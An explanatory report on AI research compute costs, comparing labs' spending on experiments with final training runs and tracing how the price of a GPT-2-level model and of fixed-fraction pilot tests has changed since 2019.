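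Rules for choosing settings partly carry over. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 H200-hours, or $240,000 at $2 per hour, to study how to divide a compute budget between more attempts per problem, more problems and more training steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose predictably with compute, then levelled off at a point that depended on the base model and the problems. Two common techniques for keeping training stable helped on problems the model solved 30–60% of the time, but destabilised training on problems it almost never solved.

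It is harder to design a series of small test runs at increasing scale for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. A researcher can shrink a model in pre-training and keep the same mix of text, but in reinforcement learning the same problems are harder for a smaller model, so shrinking the model also changes the test. Choosing easier problems might correct for this, but then the small run would no longer use the same data as the final run.

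Whether small runs can predict larger ones also depends on the measurement. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing networks at Google DeepMind and predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. The average game score extrapolated badly, so they rated each network by how often it outscored the others on the same levels. Their largest run took 10¹⁹ FLOP, about $14 of H100 time at 40% utilisation. In one of the two games, the best network size didn't always grow with compute, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

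### Little disclosure from the leading companies

No 2026 paper or system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) appears to report how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind used for reinforcement-learning experiments on their leading language models. Smaller developers usually publish the compute for only the final run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning behind its released model and states that this excludes tests, discarded runs and ablations.

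Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, but both were also final runs. The ScaleRL ablations used 4–16% of the compute of that study's longest run. At the same percentages, each test run for Xiaomi's larger model would cost roughly $100,000 to $400,000. A near-frontier experiment at 1% of the larger model's run would cost $26,000, but if the model improved along a curve like ScaleRL's, the experiment would end before the model had made much of its eventual gain.

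## How much do companies spend on experiments compared with final training runs?

Companies rarely publish what their experiments cost, but the total R&D compute spending of a few has become public. Subtracting an estimate of what the final training runs cost gives the cost of everything else. Denain and Wu did this for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs of released models accounted for less than a quarter of each company's R&D compute spending.

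| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

### Where OpenAI's $5 billion comes from

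OpenAI has not published this figure. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reported figures for 2024 were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for customers) and $1 billion for research compute.

OpenAI spread the research expense over "multiple years" in its accounts, so the $1 billion covered only part of what it spent on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. A three-year period would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share spent on final runs from 9.6% to 8%.

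The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. Most of it probably comes from GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) gives 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Even with every input at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of $5 billion.

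The other models cost much less to train. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $14–70 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

The $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training is about six times the estimated cost of the final runs. Either the estimate is much too low, or OpenAI's "training" category includes many trial runs and unreleased models. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two.

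### Matching a budget to the models it paid for

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, including post-training, and converted them to dollars with their usual formula.

They also had to decide which models each budget had paid for. Companies buy the compute for a model months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

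The length of this delay matters because budgets grow quickly. If a company's spending triples every year, moving the spending period back by another quarter reduces the budget by about 24%. OpenAI's final runs would then account for 12.6% of R&D compute instead of 9.6%. Z.ai's spending may have grown even faster. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts it at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the half-year before. But the two sets of figures don't fully agree. The breakdown puts MiniMax's spending at $142 million for three quarters, while Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for four quarters that include the same three.

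Fast growth also means a year's budget pays for pilots of future models. Some of OpenAI's experiments in 2024 were probably for models that came out well after GPT-4.5. So the 9.6% share doesn't mean that developing GPT-4.5 cost ten times as much as training it.

### How wide the error bars are

Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how much the uncertain inputs could change the result. They drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price per GPU-hour and, for poorly documented models, training FLOP. They calculated the cost of a company's final runs for each combination and used the spread of those costs as the error bars.

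Utilisation for pre-training falls between 15% and 35% in 80% of draws, and the price falls between $1.50 and $3.00 in 80% of draws. If the two vary independently, they alone spread the middle 80% of cost estimates over a factor of three. Each draw applies the same price and utilisation to all models, because Denain and Wu think these depend mostly on market conditions at the time. If each model had its own draw, high guesses for some models would cancel low guesses for others, and the result would look more certain than it is.

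Denain and Wu are less clear about the utilisation they assume for reinforcement learning, giving 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, but revenue is weak evidence of training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final runs account for 12.2% of its R&D compute spending, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is probably too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments.

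Z.ai's share is more likely to be too high. Its $216 million covers R&D compute rented from other companies, but not the cost of its own hardware.

### Dollars are not FLOP

These are shares of spending, and experiments probably perform fewer operations per dollar than final runs do. Denain and Wu don't estimate the difference, but its effect is easy to calculate if we assume a size for it.

If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would account for 18% of the computing operations in OpenAI's R&D, compared with 9.6% of the spending. Their share of operations would be 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. Final runs would account for most of OpenAI's operations only if they were more than nine times as efficient as the rest of its R&D computing.

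A gap that large is possible for very small models. The DataDecide project used 13 times as many GPU-hours as its FLOP count would imply at 40% utilisation. But a company like OpenAI probably spends most of its experiment budget on much larger models, which achieve higher utilisation.

### What the rest of the money buys

The $4.5 billion also paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, so testing ideas cost less than that.

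Unreleased models can be expensive. If OpenAI had abandoned a run the size of GPT-4.5 just before it finished, that run would have taken almost 9% of the $4.5 billion. Whether such a run counts as testing an idea depends on whether the company started it to make a product or to find out if, say, a new architecture works, although researchers may learn as much from either.

Synthetic data is also hard to classify. Generating a few billion tokens to see whether they help is an experiment, but generating a trillion for a final run is part of producing the model. None of the three companies has published a breakdown, so testing ideas could take anywhere from a small part to nearly all of the R&D compute not used for final runs.

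### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company behind the frontier could in theory skip many experiments by copying what others have found to work. It would then spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu don't think estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are enough to settle the question.

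Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and concludes that copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. That seems right, but copying may still have saved them a lot of money. Excluding final runs, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax, but it spent only 15 to 18 times as much as they did on final runs.

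The clearest example of a project with few experiments is GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model released in 2022 by EleutherAI, an open research collective. EleutherAI used about a third of its compute for preliminary work and two-thirds to train the model. These shares come from the compute hours it published, not from an outside estimate. Total compute was about 1.5 times that of the final run, compared with about 10 times for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

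One of the leading contributors to EleutherAI's project considered it exceptional to do so little testing. The team had already trained smaller models of a similar design, and was probably a bit lucky to succeed. It was also following a known recipe, whereas a frontier company has to find out whether new ideas work. EleutherAI's figure covers only one project, while OpenAI's covers everything its researchers did in a year.

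### Estimates for GPT-3 and its copy

In 2022, an outside researcher made estimates for both GPT-3's final training run and the whole project. The researcher also looked at OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3.

| Model | Final run | 90% interval | All compute | 90% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $12 million | $5–33 million | $49 million | $15–130 million | 4.1 |
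| OPT-175B (2022) | $1.7 million | $1.5–2.3 million | $6 million | $4–10 million | 3.5 |

The totals for the two projects depend on the same assumption about how much compute developers use before the final run. The researcher assumed that total compute costs 3 times as much as the final run, with a 90% interval from 2 to 5, based on intuition and a conversation with one expert at an AI company. The expert thought that preliminary work almost certainly took at least as much compute as the final run, and wouldn't have been shocked by ten times as much for a team learning from scratch.

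The researcher used the expert's even split as the lower bound, a ratio of 2, because OpenAI and Meta were experienced developers. The upper bound of 5 is roughly halfway between 2 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, and the central value of 3 is roughly halfway between 2 and 5. The ratios in the table are somewhat higher than 3. Multiplying the cost of each final run by exactly 3 would give totals of $36 million for GPT-3 and $5.1 million for OPT-175B.

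By these estimates, GPT-3's final run accounted for 24% of its total compute cost. That figure follows from the assumed multiplier, so comparing it with OpenAI's 9.6% in 2024 can't show that the share spent on experiments has grown. EleutherAI's measured ratio of 1.5 is below the assumed range, which suggests that the range was too narrow for developers in general.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's budget has grown several-fold since 2024. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies about $17 billion for 2025. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split this evenly between R&D and inference, so R&D compute would have cost about $8 billion.

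For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports from December 2025. These reports put the cost of training models that year at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. They also gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that inference cost $2.7 billion.

| Company and period | All compute | R&D compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | Press reports and an assumption about accounting |
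| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | About $8 billion | A third of the 2026 commitment, split evenly |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion | Unknown | Company commitment |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion | Unknown | Share prospectus |

Denain and Wu had hoped that share listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, but it reports "compute and infrastructure" as a single expense. This was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), and was the company's largest operating expense (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

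Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, including $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, says this expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, but no separate figure for experiments or final runs appears to have been reported from the filing. The filing does make the older press reports more believable. To reach Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year, Anthropic would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which fits the trend.

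Anthropic's filing may still help to separate R&D from the cost of serving customers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discusses an 85% margin in connection with the filing. The margin may measure something else, but if it is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, that cost was at most $2.5 billion of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At least $7.3 billion would remain for R&D and other uses, which is more than the company's entire compute bill for 2025.

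Some of the recent increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter total was for compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was twice the long-term price, the quarter's compute would have cost about $7.4 billion at the long-term price.

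A rough estimate for one recent model suggests that final runs still take a small share of R&D compute spending. Training Claude Opus 4 took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $210 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. That is 5% of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025, although some of the training may have happened in 2024, and the company released other models too.

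The check for OpenAI can use chips instead of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the company had computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of that was for R&D, those chips could supply the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra in about 32 days at 40% utilisation. That is 9% of a year's R&D compute, close to the 9.6% for 2024. If the estimate of the model's training compute is off by up to a factor of 3, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. OpenAI has probably added many chips since then, which would lower the share, but counting its other models would raise it.

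### Dividing the budget by the cost of an idea

OpenAI's 2024 figures can be used to estimate how many ideas its experiment budget could have paid for. Suppose OpenAI tested every serious idea with a pair of near-frontier experiments, each using 1% of GPT-4.5's training compute. At the middle estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5, each run would cost $3.9 million and each pair $7.8 million. If half of the $4.5 billion went to testing ideas, that half would cover about 290 ideas.

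The range is wide because every input is uncertain. The table shows the results if all the assumptions push the estimate in the same direction. In the last column, OpenAI reuses an existing baseline, so each idea needs only one new run.

| | Fewest ideas | Middle | Most ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $4.5 billion spent on testing ideas | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of one run at 1% of GPT-4.5 | $11.9 million | $3.9 million | $1.3 million |
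| Runs per idea | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per idea | $23.8 million | $7.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Ideas tested in 2024 | 48 | 290 | 2,600 |

If every idea got a test of this size, the true number would probably be closer to the middle, since the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. But most ideas probably fail in much smaller runs. Suppose each idea is first tested on a $50,000 scaling ladder, which is about the cost of the hypothetical ladder for a 100-billion-parameter model, and only one in ten continues to the pair of large runs. The average cost per idea falls to about $830,000. With half of the $4.5 billion, OpenAI could then test about 2,700 ideas, of which 270 would reach the large runs.

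The number of ideas in this calculation depends much more on the share that reach the large runs than on the price of the ladder. Doubling the ladder's price to $100,000 would reduce the number by only 6%, while letting two in ten ideas through to the large runs would cut it almost in half.

If each test instead cost $3,900, the median for Barnett's published ideas, half of the $4.5 billion would pay for about 580,000 tests. That is nearly 1,600 a day, far more than OpenAI's researchers would have time to run.

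## How has the cost of one test changed from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and since?

One test now costs far less than in 2019 if it only has to produce a model as good as GPT-2, but far more if it uses a fixed share of the largest model's training compute. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. A pilot run with 1% of the final run's compute cost about $430 for GPT-2 and about $13 million for GPT-6 Astra.

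### The price of a GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small open program for training language models. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) put the cost of OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His own nanochat run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which together rent for about $24 an hour, so it cost $73. The price fell about 590-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

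Karpathy uses CORE, a score that combines 22 benchmarks, to decide whether a model is as good as GPT-2. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how quickly eight H100s can train a model that beats that score.

| Date | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 | $288 | Original nanochat |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | Better architecture and optimiser |
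| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 | $66 | Larger batches |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | New training data |
| 9 March 2026 | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| By June 2026 | 1.65 | $40 | Further changes to the architecture |

The October figure comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, and the 1.65-hour figure comes from Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026) still listed 1.65 hours as the record in June. With a run of that length, the price has fallen almost 1,100-fold since 2019.

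Changing the training data cut the time by 27%, the largest reduction of 2026. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets, and all of them made the results worse.

Showing that a recipe beats GPT-2 costs more than a single run because scores vary between runs. Karpathy trained the 4 March version seven times, for about $340 in total, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The average was just above GPT-2's score, but three of the seven models fell short of it.

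These prices also exclude the experiments needed to find the training recipe. In *Ask HN*, a forum thread by sharemywin, one commenter suggested multiplying the $43,000 by 10 or 100 to allow for OpenAI's tuning. The $73 excludes the experiments run by contributors to an earlier project, from which nanochat borrowed many of its ideas.

Karpathy tests most ideas on a 12-layer model, which takes about five minutes to train and costs about $2. Many, but not all, of the ideas that work there also work in the full model. For example, a batch of half a million tokens suited the 12-layer model, while a 26-layer model did better with a million.

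### 32 chips or 32 boards?

The leaderboard describes the 2019 hardware as "32 TPU v3 chips", but the price fits a larger unit, the TPU v3 device. Each device was a board with four chips and eight cores, according to TechTarget. Google Cloud charged $8 an hour for a device in 2020, and its documentation calls a single device a "v3-8", after the number of cores.

Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* supports this with 2019 prices of $32 an hour for 32 cores and $8 an hour for eight. The forum thread also quotes an early claim that OpenAI had used 256 TPUs, which someone then corrected to 32. Thirty-two TPU boards have 256 cores, so the 256 was probably a count of cores.

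The amount of computation also suggests that the hardware was 32 boards rather than 32 chips. Running at peak speed for 168 hours, 32 chips could perform at most 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half of Bhatia's estimate of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2. Thirty-two boards could perform 9.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is more than the estimate.

OpenAI almost certainly used 32 boards with a total of 128 chips, so the $43,000 figure is correct if the training time is correct. Karpathy took his inputs from a Reddit thread and a model card on Hugging Face, not from OpenAI's paper. If OpenAI had used only 32 chips, training would have cost about $10,800, and the drop to $73 would have been 147-fold.

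### Cheaper hardware and better methods

The 590-fold fall comes from cheaper chips and better ways of using them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the speed of a TPU v3 chip at 12% of an H100's, so a four-chip board had about half the peak speed of an H100. A board cost $8 an hour to rent in 2019, which works out to $16.67 an hour for the peak speed of one H100. Karpathy paid about $3 an hour, so the same peak speed became about 5.6 times cheaper.

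The rest of the fall comes from needing less hardware time. OpenAI's 128 chips had the combined peak speed of about 15 H100s, so 168 hours on them equals about 2,580 H100-hours. Karpathy's run took 24 H100-hours, a 106-fold reduction. Multiplying this by the other factor, 5.6, gives the 590-fold total.

Part of the 106-fold difference comes from higher utilisation. Karpathy's run performed 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 50% of what eight H100s could do at peak speed in the same time. OpenAI's utilisation is unknown because nobody outside the company knows how many operations GPT-2 took. The two published estimates, 10²¹ and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, imply utilisation of 11% and 54%. The middle column below uses an assumed utilisation of 25%, the figure Epoch AI reports for GPT-3.

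| Source of the saving | GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP | GPT-2 took 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | GPT-2 took 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 5.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Higher utilisation | 4.6-fold | 2.0-fold | 0.9-fold |
| Fewer operations | 23-fold | 53-fold | 115-fold |
| Total | 590-fold | 590-fold | 590-fold |

In every case, needing fewer operations saved more than cheaper hardware did. Over seven years, the price of hardware fell by a factor of about 1.3 each year, while the hardware time needed roughly halved each year.

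Some of the saving in operations comes from a better balance between model size and data. If training GPT-2 took 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, then by the 6× rule it processed about 250 billion tokens, or 170 per parameter. Karpathy's January model processed 8.8 billion tokens, or about 12 per parameter (not counting some vocabulary parameters). He found that about 10.5 tokens per parameter gave the best result for a fixed amount of compute with his recipe. Better data, a newer optimiser and changes to the architecture presumably account for most of the rest of the saving, but Karpathy doesn't give a full breakdown.

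The cost of training GPT-2 has fallen by a similar factor at list prices and at discounted ones. In 2020, Google charged $2.40 an hour for boards that it could take back at short notice, and at that rate GPT-2 would have cost about $12,900. Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, estimates that a two-hour run costs about $15 on similar terms today. The cost has therefore fallen about 860-fold, compared with about 900-fold at list prices for the same two-hour run.

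Better methods don't reduce the price of a test that always takes the same number of operations. The pilot with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens costs about $170 today, at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. At the same utilisation, it would have cost about $1,400 on TPU v3 boards in 2019, about eight times today's price. If utilisation in 2019 was 25%, it would have cost $2,250, or 13 times today's price.

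Newer chips have cut the price further. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) used eight Nvidia B200s for 43 hours. By the 6× rule, that run took 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-2. One person working in the evenings could do this for $998, and the resulting model scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2.

### A race that takes seconds

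In the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest with a smaller model, contestants train a model as quickly as they can to a fixed loss based on the smallest version of GPT-2. The contest has always used eight H100s, so any gain must come from better methods or software.

The run took 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024, according to *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). By October 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds. At $24 an hour, the price of a run fell from $18 to 27 cents. That is a 68-fold improvement in less than two and a half years, far faster than the 2.5-fold a year for the full GPT-2.

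Brunborg then cut the record to 6.7 seconds, or about 4 cents, but the method makes this record hard to compare with earlier ones. While the GPUs train the model, the CPUs build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens. The table lists which tokens usually follow a given sequence, and the model receives the most common ones as hints. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other repeated texts, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain, however, came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes.

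Looking up the next word legitimately reduces loss, but it may not give the model the other abilities that people associate with a lower loss. Methods developed to improve one narrow measure may work only for that measure. CORE is broader, covering 22 benchmarks, but nanochat's contributors have also spent months improving that one score. The 590-fold fall is therefore probably an overestimate for a model that matches GPT-2 in every respect.

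Most speedrun records were small improvements, often of 1% or less. A single run costs cents, but a researcher may need many repeats to distinguish a 0.5% gain from noise.

### One percent of each final run

A GPT-2-sized test may be too small to show whether an idea will work in a company's next frontier model. The second comparison therefore sets the test's compute at a fixed percentage of the final run's, and the table uses 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

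These fractions are assumptions because no company publishes the share it uses to test each idea. But the two smaller ones match the limits OpenAI gave for the runs behind its GPT-4 forecasts. Some pilots are much larger. Cottier and colleagues calculate that the smaller versions of GPT-3 together took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 14% of the main model's compute.

The first price for each test uses the compute prices of the time. The second is what the same operations would cost on H100s today, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

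| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final run**, FLOP | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Price then | $43,000 | $4.6 million | $80 million | $1.3 billion |
| Price today | $3,200 | $440,000 | $30 million | $1.3 billion |
| **1% test**, FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²³ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Price then | $430 | $46,000 | $800,000 | $13 million |
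| Price today | $32 | $4,400 | $300,000 | $13 million |
| **0.1% test**, FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²² | 9.4 × 10²³ |
| Price then | $43 | $4,600 | $80,000 | $1.3 million |
| Price today | $3.20 | $440 | $30,000 | $1.3 million |
| **0.01% test**, FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 9.4 × 10²² |
| Price then | $4.30 | $460 | $8,000 | $130,000 |
| Price today | $0.32 | $44 | $3,000 | $130,000 |

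The GPT-3 price comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (Li), which uses the lowest cloud price for Nvidia's V100 in 2020. The outside researcher's central estimate was much higher, at $12 million. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million assuming OpenAI owned its chips, and find that estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average. The table uses $80 million because the other prices are also for rented chips. GPT-6 Astra's price is the FLOP estimate converted at today's rates, so it could be off by a factor of 3 or more.

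General inflation makes little difference. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 30% since 2019, so the $430 test would cost about $560 in today's money.

The growth from one generation to the next is the same for all three fractions.

| Step | Growth in FLOP | Growth in price at the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 137-fold | 107-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67-fold | 17-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 45-fold | 17-fold |
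| GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra | 410,000-fold | 31,000-fold |

The published range for GPT-2's compute puts the first step in FLOP between 63-fold and 314-fold. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain, and an error in it would make either the step to GPT-4 or the step from it too large, and the other too small.

In 2019, a 1% test of GPT-2 took an afternoon on a few processors. A 1% test of GPT-6 Astra takes 6.6 million H100-hours, or about four weeks on 10,000 H100s. Even a 0.01% test of Astra takes 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 40 times the compute used to train GPT-2.

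### How fast final runs have become more expensive

GPT-2 is a misleading starting point for dollar costs because it wasn't one of the most expensive models of its day. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models released between late 2015 and 2023, each in the top ten for training compute when it was released.

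Their main method assumes that the developer owns the chips. It starts with the purchase price of the hardware, including servers and networking, which is assumed to lose about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. The cost of a training run is the value lost during the hours it used the hardware, plus electricity. A second method multiplies chip-hours by cloud prices. It gives higher costs but almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year.

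If the cost of a frontier model grew 2.4-fold a year up to GPT-4, such a model would have cost about $1.1 million in early 2019, or about $2.2 million at cloud prices. The cloud figure is about 50 times the price of GPT-2. A 1% test of a typical frontier model would then have cost about $22,000 in 2019, rather than the $430 based on GPT-2, and the rise to $13 million would be about 600-fold rather than 31,000-fold.

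From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI's models fit the general trend well. The price in the table rises from $4.6 million to $1.3 billion in about six years, or around 2.5-fold a year. Since GPT-4, it has risen about 2.3-fold a year.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend gives about $720 million for the middle of 2026. Their method gives roughly half the cloud price, so the comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra is about $660 million. The data are too rough to support so close a match, but costs still seem to be following the trend. Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, $390 million, is also close to the trend, which gives about $440 million at cloud prices.

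Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that individual cost estimates are less reliable than growth rates, and that the growth rates also need caution. Small differences in the rate compound, so seven years of growth at 2.0-fold a year gives a 128-fold rise, while 2.9-fold a year gives a rise of about 1,700-fold.

Estimates of GPT-4's cost vary partly because some include more than the final training run. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates the model's total cost at half a billion dollars, based on leaks that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022. One percent of that total would be $5 million, but a pilot that used 1% of the final run's compute would have cost about $800,000 in rented chips.

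A company needs even more money upfront to buy the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, 20 times the amount they attribute to the final run. To run a test with 1% of the final run's compute, OpenAI needed either the whole cluster for 1% of the training time or 1% of the cluster, worth about $8 million, for the full training time.

### Did published tests keep up?

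The compute behind published ideas grew about 2.5-fold a year by Barnett's count. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, the compute of OpenAI's largest models grew about 3.7-fold a year. If both rates are right, the compute for a typical published test has shrunk relative to that for the largest run.

Barnett's trend reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, so it is possible to work backwards to the size of a typical test in earlier years.

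| Year | Typical published test (FLOP) | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 × 10²⁰ | GPT-3 | 0.19% |
| 2023 | 1 × 10²² | GPT-4 | 0.05% |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10²³ | GPT-6 Astra | 0.02% |

The share falls about elevenfold in six years, but the typical published test still becomes more expensive, from about $9,000 at 2020 prices to about $220,000 today. Its price rises much more slowly than that of a fixed fraction, while the price of training a GPT-2 falls.

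The size of the drop is very uncertain. At the top of Barnett's confidence interval, the share falls by less than half over the six years, and at the bottom it falls almost 70-fold. The newest ideas on the list are also well above the trend line. Those from 2024 had a median of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.6% of GPT-4's compute, which is a larger share than the trend gives for 2020. By contrast, the main published runs in the late-2025 papers from DeepSeek and Moonshot add up to only 0.003–0.005% of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

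A shrinking share could mean that researchers have become better at learning from small runs, through methods such as hyperparameter transfer. If so, companies need less compute for each test than a fixed share would suggest.

But the gap could also come from comparing different companies. Barnett's list covers ideas used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, while the table compares them with models from OpenAI, which has more compute than DeepSeek and publishes less about its methods. The recent tests from DeepSeek and Moonshot look much larger when compared with each developer's own flagship model, at 1–2% of that model's compute.

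Papers also tend to report the first tests of an idea rather than the final pilot a company runs before adopting it. If final pilots have grown with the models while published tests have not, the trend in papers would understate how much compute a company now uses to judge an idea. The gap in growth rates is therefore weak evidence that companies now test ideas at a smaller share of full scale.

### Which comparison to use

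The price of a fixed result is most useful for working out who can do research on language models. A student can now afford an experiment that needed a $43,000 model in 2019. The price also matters for laws that limit compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed one model of that quality in 2019 but would now allow about 53, using the middle estimate for GPT-2.

A fixed number of operations is better for measuring the price of hardware because it leaves out improvements in training methods. It also suits an idea, like the invented optimiser, that needs the same experiment whatever the size of the final model. A company could test the optimiser on the same small models each year, and the bill would fall as chips became cheaper.

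Testing at a fixed fraction of the final run's compute suits ideas whose value changes with scale, such as the invented architecture. As the final run grows, the company must either extrapolate further from its pilot or pay for a larger one. If it always uses a pair of runs at 1% of the final run's compute, the cost of testing one idea rises from about $1.6 million for GPT-4 to $26 million for GPT-6 Astra.

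## How is the cost of a test divided between compute and labour?

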